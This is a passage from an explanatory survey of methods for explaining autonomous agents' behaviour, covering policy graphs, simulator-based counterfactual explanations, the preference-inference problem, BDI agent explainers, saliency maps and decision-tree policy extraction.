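In the divided kitchen, a surrogate built from a graph that left out the partner's position scored zero. Yet Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that interpretability and reliability hardly differed among the four graphs there. Both measures are calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so they can look good even when the graph leaves out something essential. Running the surrogate tests the graph against what happens in the environment, but this requires an environment where the surrogate can act safely.

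A robot that charges when its battery is low and one that charges after four o'clock could deliver the same number of parcels, so each would be a perfect surrogate for the other if judged only by performance. Gimenez-Abalos therefore goes too far in arguing that when the surrogate and the original agent perform equally well, the graph's explanations must capture the same processes as the original. A surrogate that scores higher than the original is also a warning, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note, because the graph may have captured a different policy. A small performance gap supports a graph less strongly than a large gap counts against it.

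### Asking a simulator

A policy graph has no data on actions the agent never took. If a robot has never gone left at a junction, the graph cannot be used to explain why. An explainer with a simulator can try the action and see what happens.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an explainer, AXIS, and tests it on simulated traffic. AXIS is based on a theory of how people pick causes: a factor explains an event better if, across similar imagined situations, the event still happens when the factor is present but not when it is absent. A language model proposes these situations, and a simulator works out what would happen in them.

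When a user asks about a vehicle's action, the language model receives a description of the scene. It then chooses one of four queries:

- `remove` reruns the scene without a particular vehicle.
- `whatif` makes a vehicle do something else from a given time.
- `add` puts in a new vehicle with its own destination.
- `what` looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

The simulator runs the query and returns the new movements, along with the vehicle's rewards for things such as avoiding collisions. The language model drafts an explanation and either sends another query or stops, with a limit of ten rounds. It then combines everything into one answer.

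In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and brakes to turn right. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and the user asks why. AXIS removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. It then makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, and the drive becomes slower and less safe. Finally, it checks vehicle 2, which was only giving way. AXIS answers that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had blocked its path. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 got the cause wrong, writing that vehicle 1 had created space by moving ahead.

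The researchers tested five language models, each with and without AXIS, in ten scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness against an expert's account. It also tried to predict the vehicle's goal and next action from the explanation.

| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
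| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but goal prediction improved for only four and next-action prediction for only two. Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of next actions, so some of the explanations did not help it. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about ten percentage points, which makes many of the differences uncertain.

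The comparison also favours AXIS because, for each question, the researchers reported the explanation from the round with the best combined rating for correctness and preference. This selection isn't possible for a model without the simulator, which has no rounds, or for a real user, who has no expert's account to compare the explanations with. The lack of human raters also matters, because the judge marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, details that Gyevnár and colleagues think people might find superfluous.

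AXIS did worst when other drivers behaved irrationally or were hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone obeys the rules, so they never tested what would happen if a driver did something foolish. They also sometimes lost track of earlier rounds. In the seventh round, for example, Llama removed a vehicle it had not tested before and based its whole explanation on that result. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well generate better queries.

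Even with a better language model, AXIS would still need an accurate simulator. The simulator has to reproduce how the streets work and how each agent would respond to a change. If it wrongly predicts that vehicle 0 would have stayed in its lane, AXIS will confidently name vehicle 1 as the cause.

### What the counts leave out

An explanation from a policy graph can include only what the graph's predicates describe. If the engineer records the robot's battery but not the time of day, the explanation for the right turn will be the battery, even if the robot actually turns because of the time. In the driving study, one predicate covered every pedestrian in the road ahead, including police officers and construction workers. Montese and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the cases where a driver seemed not to stop for someone at a crossing.

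Choosing predicates by how well they predict an agent's next action can favour the wrong ones. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an agent at a traffic light that is rewarded for going up on green and penalised for going up on red. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks at random among the three moves that carry no penalty. Because green is rare, a graph that groups green with yellow leaves less overall uncertainty about the agent's next action than one that groups yellow with red, but it hides the one decision that earns the reward.

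Adding predicates creates the opposite problem, because it spreads the same observations over more states. The 11 driving predicates allow 122,880 combinations, while the 830 drives contain only about 33,000 recorded moments. Most combinations never occur on real roads, but those that occur only once or twice give very poor estimates. In the robot example, 70 right turns in 100 runs put the true rate between roughly 60 and 80 per cent, whereas 7 right turns in 10 runs would be compatible with anything from 40 to 90 per cent.

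The states that most need explaining are often rare. Near the end of one Overcooked run, an agent holding soup came across an onion on the counter. It kept turning around and trying to interact with the onion, and never served the soup. The graph could not explain this behaviour because it did not contain that state. The researchers guessed that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while its hands were full.

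Policy graphs also assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next action. Suppose the depot had secretly recalled the robot in 70 of the 100 runs, and it turned right in exactly those runs. The intention to charge would then be 0.90 in the recalled runs and 0.10 in the rest. The average would still be 0.66, but it would not describe any individual run.

Guessed desires have a similar weakness, since the graph can only attribute purposes that someone has suggested. In one recorded drive, the vehicle braked when another car cut in. The explanation generated from the graph was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious purpose was to avoid a crash, but collision avoidance was not among the suggested desires. The low values did at least indicate that the explanation was poor.

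A wrong guess can also score well. If the only road to the charger passes a bakery, the robot's intention to pass the bakery scores at least as high as its intention to charge. The graph supports both explanations, and we can only rule one out with background knowledge about what robots need.

Agents with several goals are even harder to explain. In the Overcooked run with the onion, the agent had high intentions to cook in both pots for a while, then used one of them. The graph showed the choice but not the reason for it, and the researchers concluded that the agent was choosing at random. Similarly, the graph currently represents a driver's desires to change lanes and to stay safe as two separate probabilities. Montese wants future graphs to show whether pursuing one intention helps, hinders or has no effect on another.

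### Whether behaviour can settle what an agent wants

More runs, better predicates and a good simulator would fix many of these problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that would remain even if the observer knew exactly what the agent does in every state. The paper is concerned with machines that learn what people want by watching what they do, but its argument applies to artificial agents too.

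One approach splits an agent into a reward function R, which measures how much the agent values each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both parts from it, so any pair for which p(R) = π fits the evidence.

Take a version of the delivery robot that always turns right at the junction when its battery is low. The natural reading is that it wants to keep running and plans sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs that produce any given policy:

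| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and follows a fixed routine |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | It hates turning right here, and always does what it hates most |

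The two members of each pair choose the same action in every state, so no observation can distinguish them, not even the rerun that would tell a battery rule from a clock rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation would not identify the sensible pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the evidence can generate the policy with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three odd pairs are nearly as simple as the policy, because a few lines of code turn it into any of them. A sensible pair has to specify real goals and real biases, which they expect to take more code. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the sensible pair also gives a rival of about the same length with the opposite goals. The result depends on the programming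 language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the result holds for any reasonable language, though they concede that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting where the robot will go next, but it does matter for acting on the robot's behalf or improving it. Suppose an engineer installs a much better planner and keeps the same reward function. If that function rewards the robot for staying in operation, the robot will get better at reaching chargers. If it penalises right turns, which the old planner perversely chose anyway, the robot will stop turning right.

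Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about the agent's goals or rationality which they cannot derive from its behaviour. In intention-aware policy graphs, these come from the explainee, who specifies the desires and assumes that the agent tends to bring about what it wants. Turning right raises the chance of charging from 0.66 to 0.90 on every reading, but saying that the robot turned right "because it wanted to charge" depends on the explainee's assumptions. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), from the group that developed these graphs, accepts that it is uncertain whether anyone can infer intentions from observation alone. With artificial agents, investigators can sometimes use evidence other than behaviour. For example, a design document showing that the developers rewarded the robot for staying charged would make the perverse reading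 very hard to believe.

An agent's expectations are easier to infer than its desires. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals, an observer can infer from its policy how it expects the world to respond to its actions. The method gives the agent goals that work like bets. For example, an engineer could tell the robot to call a lift ten times and let it choose whether success means that the lift comes promptly at least seven times or that it comes late at least four times. A competent robot picks the more likely option. By varying the numbers and noting where the robot switches, the engineer can estimate how often it expects the lift to be prompt.

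In a test on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error in the recovered probabilities was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goals' depth (the number of steps they involve), so quadrupling the depth roughly halved the error. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumption behind the main proof, but they did well enough on average for the result to hold.

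This result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's. They show that an agent's goals and competence are ambiguous, but here the observer chooses the goals and assumes that the agent pursues them competently. The method also requires an agent that accepts new goals, so an observer cannot offer bets to a robot with one built-in goal.

Real agents are also better at some goals than others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore looks for guarantees about one transition at a time, meaning a particular action that leads from one state to another. If the agent reliably reaches goals built around a transition, the observer can bound the error in the probability recovered for it. If a delivery robot navigates streets well but uses lifts badly, an engineer could recover a trustworthy model of the streets from its behaviour, and would need another way to find out what it expects of lifts.

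## Building an agent that reports its own beliefs, goals and plans

An observer who sees only behaviour has to make assumptions about an agent's goals. A designer can avoid this by writing the goals into the program and making the agent act on them, as in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The agent can then explain its actions from its own records, but these don't contain everything that led to an action, and people don't always find the explanations helpful.

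### From an event to an action

A step in a BDI agent's plan can be a further goal, with plans of its own. Suppose a programmer gives the delivery robot these plans:

- Continue the round (choose one)
  - Deliver now, if there is enough charge to reach the house and get back to a charger
    - Go straight
    - Hand over the parcel
  - Recharge, if the battery is below 20 per cent
    - Reach a charger (choose one)
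      - Turn right, if the right-hand charger is free
      - Turn left, if the left-hand charger is free
    - Dock

AgentSpeak is a programming language for agents of this kind, and Jason is a platform that runs an extended version of it. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 paper on explaining AgentSpeak agents, distinguish relevant plans, which match an event, from applicable plans, whose conditions also hold according to the agent's beliefs. At the junction, the robot goes through these steps:

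1. An event occurs. Reaching the junction gives the robot the goal "continue the round", and a new goal counts as an event.
2. The robot finds the relevant plans, which are to deliver now and to recharge.
3. It checks their conditions. The battery is at 12 per cent, and the trip to the house and back to a charger takes 15, so only recharging is applicable.
4. It adopts that plan as an intention.
5. It starts on the plan's first step. This is another goal, "reach a charger", so the robot goes through the same process again. Both chargers are free, and it picks the one on the right.
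6. It turns right, then checks its sensors and messages before the next step.

BDI systems differ in how they choose among several applicable plans. Jason takes the one the programmer wrote first. Other systems use priorities set by the designer or evaluate the plans when choosing.

### Reading the reasons off the tree

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff represents an agent's plans as a tree and gives rules for deriving an explanation from it. The explanation consists of desires, beliefs and preferences between options ("valuings"). Psychologists have found that people use the same three concepts to explain their own actions.

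| Reason | Where the rules find it | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | The goals above the action, except those that only offer a choice | The robot wants to recharge |
| Belief that made the action possible | The conditions on the path down to the action | The battery is below 20 per cent; the right-hand charger is free |
| Belief that ruled out an alternative | The failed conditions of the other options | There isn't enough charge to deliver first |
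| Valuing | The options that were available but not chosen | The robot prefers the right-hand charger to the left-hand one |

The rules also include any precondition of the action itself, such as a clear path, unless an earlier step made it true. They leave out "continue the round" because "I want to recharge" gives the listener more information.

If the question includes an alternative, the rules remove any reasons that would explain the alternative equally well. An engineer who asks "Why right instead of left?" gets only two of the five reasons: the right-hand charger was free, and the robot preferred it. The low battery is left out because it would have sent the robot to either charger. A customer who asks why the robot didn't go straight on gets all five reasons, because delivering and recharging separate at the top of the tree and share no reasons that could be removed. The customer's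 answer therefore includes the preference between two chargers, which has no bearing on the parcel.

If the battery had been at 18 per cent, both delivering and recharging would have been applicable. Had the robot still recharged, it would have reported that it preferred recharging to delivering, rather than that it lacked the charge to deliver first. An outside observer needs something like potential intention to distinguish a robot that could not deliver from one that chose not to, whereas the BDI robot can look up which was the case.

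The reported preference is less certain than the beliefs, because the rules infer it from the agent not taking an available option. This is reasonable for an agent that compares its options, but a robot that picks at random would seem to have preferences too. Winikoff has a separate rule for agents that take the first applicable plan, which reports no preference. Winikoff and colleagues use that rule for Jason, and add preferences only if someone has supplied them. If a designer labels a choice wrongly, the robot will therefore report preferences it never had.

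Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, divide "Why did you perform this action?" into five questions:

- What was the action for?
- What makes that goal worth pursuing?
- How does the action bring the goal about?
- Why did it happen when it did?
- What ruled out the other options?

The robot can answer the first, fourth and fifth questions. It cannot explain from its tree why turning right leads to a charger, because that knowledge is in its map. It also cannot explain why it should recharge below 20 per cent rather than 10, because the programmer typed the number without a reason. The explanation leaves out how the robot arrived at 15 per cent for the trip and whether its battery sensor was working.

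### Earlier explainers

Explaining a program's reasoning from its own records is an older method than BDI agents. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) traces it to MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s that chained if-then rules. MYCIN could originally print the rule it was considering, to help with debugging. Its developers then made it keep a trace of the rules it had used. When MYCIN asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see which conclusion the question served, or later type HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion.

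The weakness of these traces became clear when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours their teeth, but nobody had put this reason in the rule base, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not justify it. Southwick adds that the traces included rules that existed only for housekeeping or efficiency, and that everyone got the same answer regardless of what they knew.

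MYCIN explained conclusions and requests for information, whereas Debrief, which Johnson built in 1994, explained the actions of agents in simulated air combat. The agent recalls the situation in which it made a decision, then replays the decision with parts of that situation changed. The delivery robot could use this method by restoring its beliefs at the junction, raising the battery reading to 60 per cent and checking whether it still decides to turn right. An outside explainer with a simulator runs much the same test, but here the agent uses its own decision procedure. The method can therefore reveal influences on a decision that no designer had labelled as reasons.

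Later work on military training simulations moved the explainer into a separate module. Van Lent and colleagues built one in 2004 for simulated small units, and Core and colleagues worked in 2006 on modules that could serve different simulations. Harbers and colleagues report that the developers found the simulations differed greatly in how "explanation-friendly" they were. In the best case, a simulation represented behaviour as goals and as actions with preconditions and effects, which the module could import automatically. In the worst case, it contained only procedural rules, and someone had to write a second description of the behaviour by hand. Such a description may not match what the simulation does, particularly after someone changes the simulation.

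### Which reasons people prefer to hear

A large tree can produce a long explanation, so researchers have tested which parts people want. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents* (2010), Broekens, Harbers and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations of 11 actions by an agent making pancakes. Ten people saw each action explained by the nearest goal above it in the tree, ten by the belief that made it possible, and ten by the next goal or action. Explanations using the goal above were rated slightly higher on average, but the best type varied by action, and for some actions explanations using the next goal or action were rated higher. When participants composed their own explanations from the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides its goal.

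This is compatible with the finding of Wang and colleagues that a goal on its own was nearly useless, because the two studies used different kinds of goal. Wang and colleagues used the robot's high-level goal, which their participants already knew, while Broekens and colleagues used the goal closest to the action. For example, "to make the batter" explains fetching a bowl better than "to make pancakes" does.

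Preferences were missing from the pancake study. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked people to imagine that a phone assistant had bought them a bus ticket home without being asked, although they usually walked or cycled. Participants ranked five explanations made from four elements:

- beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available
- a valuing, which was that the bus was quicker than walking and that the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user
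- a desire, which was to allow the user to catch the bus
- a link, which was that catching the bus required a ticket

The explanation with beliefs and the valuing came first. The one with all four elements and the one with only the valuing came next, with no clear difference between them, and the two without a valuing came last. In the statistical model, the odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high if it included a valuing, 2.3 times as high if it included beliefs and 1.7 times as high if it included a desire, but 69 per cent lower if it included a link. Winikoff and Sidorenko note that Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer also found in 2010 that people hardly ever chose links. But only the longest of the five explanations contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

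Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single belief or goal, as in some earlier systems, are too short. The evidence for this is good, since it agrees with the pancake study. The factor of 11 is less certain because it is based on five texts about one bus ticket. In that story, the valuing was also the only element that explained why the bus was better than walking. People may want to hear whatever determined the choice, which at the junction was a belief about the battery. When a preference determines the choice, a Jason agent has difficulty reporting it, because its program may record the preference only in the order of its plans.

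In the 2026 study, Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The contrastive explanations were much shorter, and their typical length stopped increasing once the full explanation had more than 10 reasons. Winikoff then recruited people online to read about three actions by a pancake robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding people who failed attention checks or rated trust inconsistently.

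People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. On a 5-point scale, the median trust scores were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. When participants later compared the two types directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

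Neither type produced clearly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none. One of these scenarios closely resembles the delivery robot's turn. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The full explanation was that the battery was low, the drone's goal was to support rescue operations, it was not yet at the station, and there were no new requests.

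Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce confidence. The explanation probably also did little because every participant had already read that the battery was low. The mention of "no new requests" may even have confused people who had just read that the drone had accepted one. The study gives a reason to leave out what the delivery customer already knows, but little reason to withhold an explanation, since the customer cannot see the robot's battery.

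The contrastive explanation for the drone was worse. It explained that the drone had flown towards the station instead of charging because it had not arrived yet. Most people would want to know why it had left the rescuer waiting, and participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff blames a similar mismatch for the result in a pancake scenario, where the explanation contrasted using a spatula with tossing the pancake, and recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

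### Current tools

Wang and colleagues gave a Jason robot a built-in explainer that also decides when to speak. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that its user would expect next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so the same sequence isn't explained again. Each user can have a separate list, since the person who ordered the cleaning knows more than someone who has just walked into the kitchen. The explanation gives the conditions behind the robot's current intentions and what the robot will do about those conditions.

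Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, developed a method for finding where a person's expectations differ from what happened. Two participants each have a trace of the percepts, beliefs, plans and actions they think occurred. One asks why the agent did or didn't do something. The other names a plan, and they then discuss which beliefs led to it and where those beliefs came from. The dialogue ends when they accept each other's account or find a difference in what the agent perceived, which plans it had or which plan took priority.

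In one example, a human asks why a planetary rover did not drive on to its sampling site. The human and the rover agree that it was at the waypoint and had the goal of reaching the site, but the human thinks the terrain was safe, while the rover had perceived that it no longer was. In another, a human expects an inspection robot to check a wall, but it checks some barrels because its program gives them priority.

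Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends and that, if the participants disagree about which action should have happened, some dialogue will lead to a cause of the disagreement. The proof assumes that both participants reason correctly from their own traces, which people often fail to do. Software also played the human in these examples. For the delivery customer to use the method, someone would first have to write out the customer's expectations as beliefs and plans.

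Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, generate explanations for different readers from the logs of a Jason agent. Their example is a household robot that refuses to bring its owner another beer because the owner has reached a daily limit. They describe the same refusal at three levels:

- For developers, a list of 12 events includes each new reasoning cycle and the completion of each internal operation.
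- For designers, the robot has a goal it cannot accomplish with any applicable plan, so it handles the failure with a plan called `too_much_beer`.
- For users, the robot checked the daily limit and found that it could not satisfy the request.

The software explains an event by selecting the earlier events that caused it, at the level the reader has chosen. The prototype produces only the first two levels. The third requires someone to specify which events matter to users, so the version the delivery customer would need does not exist yet.

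Winikoff and colleagues attach a time to every belief, plan and action, because agents often repeat actions. In their example, a cleaning robot believes at step 1 that there is no rubbish at its location. At step 2 it believes there is some, so it picks the rubbish up. Without the times, an explanation that cited both beliefs would contradict itself. They also define two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, so that one agent can ask another for its reasons.

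Their prototype has some gaps. They translated the cleaning robot's record into the explainer's format by hand, although they expect to automate this. The explainer also doesn't yet fully handle plans triggered by a change of belief. A programmer could well write the delivery robot's recharging plan this way, to start as soon as the robot comes to believe its battery is low.

These tools differ in who produces the explanation:

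| Explainer | What it uses | Who explains |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Its own trace of rules | The system itself (reflexive) |
| Debrief | Replays of the agent's own decisions | The agent (reflexive) |
| Modules for military simulations | Whatever the simulation provides | A separate program (external) |
| The robot of Wang and colleagues | Its current intentions and their conditions | The agent (reflexive) |
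| The dialogue of Dennis and Oren | Two traces | The agent, if it takes part (reflexive); otherwise, two observers (external) |
| The levels of Yan and colleagues | The agent's logs | A separate program (external) |
| The explainer of Winikoff and colleagues | Records that the agent sends while it runs | A separate program works out the reasons, and the agent passes them on |

External programs that read an agent's goals and beliefs from its records have much the same information as reflexive explainers. Winikoff and colleagues chose a separate program because it leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged, but such a program can only explain what the agent has reported to it.

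### Drawbacks and replies

**The agent can give only the reasons its designer wrote down.** The robot can cite the 20 per cent threshold but cannot justify it, just as MYCIN could not justify its rule about tetracycline. Harbers and colleagues suggest adding the missing information to the agent's model. A designer could attach a note to the threshold explaining that flat batteries strand robots on the pavement. But the note would play no part in the decision. If someone later raised the threshold to 40 per cent to protect an ageing battery, the robot would still give the old reason.

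Southwick describes a more robust solution, a 1981 system called XPLAIN. Its designer, William Swartout, wrote down facts and principles about the domain instead of writing the rules directly. A program generator then turned them into a working program and recorded which principles had led to which parts. This record served as the justifications. The approach requires an explicit model of the whole domain, and the justifications still lack any reasons the designers leave out of it.

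**The explanation uses the designer's vocabulary.** Harbers and colleagues built an agent that plays a job candidate in training for negotiators. The first version explained that it proposed a 40-hour week because it wanted to "explore each other's wishes on working hours". They then rewrote its goals without changing its behavior, and the new version explained the same proposal by saying it wanted enough time to prepare for a trip around the world. Harbers and colleagues consider the second explanation much more useful, and a trainee probably would too.

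The example also shows that a goal in a BDI program can be little more than a label. If nothing about the agent's behaviour depends on the trip, citing the trip tells readers how the programmer imagined the agent, but not what caused the proposal. Similarly, the beer robot's designer-level explanation is informative mainly because someone named the plan `too_much_beer`. If the plan were called `plan_7`, readers would learn only that the robot was handling a failure. Before relying on a stated goal, an engineer should change or remove it and see whether the agent acts differently. The delivery robot's goal of recharging passes this test if the robot stops visiting chargers when the engineer deletes the goal.

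**Modelling takes a lot of work.** Someone has to write the plans, their conditions and any preferences, and the fullest explanations also need the preconditions and effects of each action. Some of this work is avoidable. Jason can produce the logs without extra code from the programmer, and Winikoff and colleagues' method gives a less detailed explanation when preconditions are missing.

Language models could write some of an agent's beliefs and plans. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting generative models suggest these, while explicit rules decide which ones the agent adopts, for instance after a feasibility check or human approval. But Winikoff and colleagues warn that generated plans lack a stable symbolic structure, which may make the agent's behaviour harder to trace.

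**Learned perception stays unexplained.** An agent's beliefs usually come from other software. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which pairs a BDI agent with an explainer, expects a separate module to process raw sensor data before the agent interprets the result as beliefs. If a neural network wrongly detects a van blocking the pavement, the robot will truthfully say that it turned because it believed the way was blocked. The explainer receives both the raw sensor data and the corresponding beliefs, so an engineer could look at the camera image and see that there was no van. But the BDI records cannot help the engineer find out why the network detected one.

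**Existing opaque agents cannot be converted.** A robot that learned its policy by trial and error has no plans or goals for these tools to read. A designer could write a BDI program that behaves similarly, but it would be a new agent with different reasons. Winikoff suggests in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that the rules for contrastive explanations might work on a policy graph, using beliefs and intentions that an observer attributes to the agent. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in a short follow-up with the same title as their 2025 paper, propose extending their levels to neural and language-model agents. Both proposals would explain opaque agents in terms of beliefs and goals, but an outside program would have inferred these, so the agent's goals would be as uncertain as in any other explanation based on behaviour.

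## Trained policies: analysing the network or training a readable one

Developers whose robot learned its policy by trial and error can keep the neural network and have an external explainer analyse it, or they can train an agent with a policy or values that people can read. A readable agent can also be a reflexive explainer if developers add a component that composes answers.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews research up to 2024 on both analysing a trained network and training a readable policy. Of the 238 papers directly about explaining reinforcement learning agents, 55 compared their explanations with another method's and 55 included a user study, so at least 128 did neither.

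### Finding what the network responds to

A saliency map is a copy of the agent's camera image or game screen, with colour over the parts that most affect its output. Saulières found 32 papers that used saliency maps to explain an agent's actions. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made theirs for agents that play Atari video games, by blurring the screen one patch at a time:

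1. Give the network the current screen and record its logits, which are the scores for each action that it then turns into probabilities.
2. Blur a small area of the screen. This hides detail without adding anything new, whereas a grey square would introduce edges of its own.
3. Run the network on the blurred screen and record the new logits.
4. Score the area by half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, S = ½ Σₐ (ℓₐ − ℓ′ₐ)².
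5. Repeat this across the screen in five-pixel steps, and give the areas with the highest scores the brightest colour.

In a constructed example, the delivery robot steers by camera, and its logits at the junction are 2.0 for turning right and 1.0 for going straight. Blurring the charger's sign changes them to 1.2 and 1.6, so the sign scores ½(0.8² + 0.6²) = 0.5. Blurring a tree only changes the logit for going straight, to 0.9, so the tree scores 0.005. The map shows a bright sign and a dim tree. Squaring removes the direction of each change, so the sign would look just as bright if it had made the robot less likely to turn right.

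Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents whose flaw they already knew. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three games. For some agents these pixels showed the move an expert program would make, and for others they were random. Both groups learned to score at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games.

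The maps also helped 31 students compare one agent of each kind playing Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. After watching ordinary videos, 48 per cent thought the agent that relied on hints had the more robust strategy, and 35 per cent chose the other. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 26 per cent chose the agent that relied on hints and 58 per cent chose the other.

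Saliency maps can also help developers find faults. One agent played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and its map suggested that it was not tracking the ghosts it had to avoid. The researchers therefore checked the reward and noticed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

Other methods suit agents that receive a list of numbers instead of an image. SHAP, which Saulières found in 13 papers on explaining actions, estimates how much each input contributes to the agent's output by removing it from many different combinations of inputs. LIME makes small random changes to the inputs and fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses. The weights in that model show which inputs matter in situations close to the one being explained, though not necessarily elsewhere.

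A counterfactual state answers "Why right instead of straight on?" by showing a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. A list of weights or a saliency map does not answer that question directly. For images, a generative network can draw the counterfactual state, but the result may be impossible. One such method explained why an agent moved Ms. Pac-Man right instead of left by producing a screen with no Ms. Pac-Man in it.

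### Testing what people read into the maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect the output, but people usually want to know what the agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also used the maps to explain its behaviour. They had tested only three of the claims with further experiments.

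Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims using versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state, such as the position of a brick. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces screens that the game could never show, and a network's response to such a screen may reveal little about normal play.

| What the maps suggested | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
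| In Breakout, the agent has learned to aim at a tunnel through the bricks | They moved the bricks sideways and mirrored the screen | The tunnel's brightness depended on where it was |
| In Amidar, a game of covering a maze while avoiding enemies, the agent uses the displayed score as a guide | They froze the score, counted it down, reset it or made it random | The agent played worse, by varying amounts, but the score stayed about as bright |
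| In Amidar, the agent watches for enemies that are close | They moved enemies nearer and further away | The enemies' brightness hardly changed |

The third claim had come from watching the maps, where nearby enemies seemed brighter. Measurements over 1,000 frames cast doubt on it, because distance and brightness had a statistically significant relationship for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions. When the researchers then changed the enemies' positions, no relationship was significant.

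The Amidar map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, since changing the score harmed its play. But the map could not be used to predict which changes would do the most harm. Across the different changes, the loss of reward correlated only weakly with the change in brightness (between 0.04 and 0.27).

These experiments used one type of agent and two games, so they don't refute the other claims in the literature, but they show that a bright area is only a starting point for an explanation. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should follow. For the delivery robot, an engineer might write: "The charger's sign is bright, so the robot has learned to recognise chargers and will turn towards one." The engineer can then test this by moving the charger in a simulator.

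Saliency maps may not help people predict what an agent will do. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a test in which people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves about as well from plain screenshots as from maps of salient objects. The researchers thought more practice with the maps might have helped.

### Copying the network into a decision tree

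A decision tree is easier to follow than a heat map because each branch gives an explicit condition. Trees are the most common type of surrogate in Saulières's survey, at 17 of the 34 papers. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that trains a tree to imitate a network:

1. Run the current policy, which in the first round is the network itself, and record the states it reaches.
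2. Label each state with the action the network would take there, and add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from the examples, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a tree on the sample.
5. Repeat the process with the new tree as the current policy, then keep the tree that performs best in tests.

Running the tree in later rounds matters because the tree makes mistakes and gets into situations the network would have avoided. The tree then learns what the network would do there.

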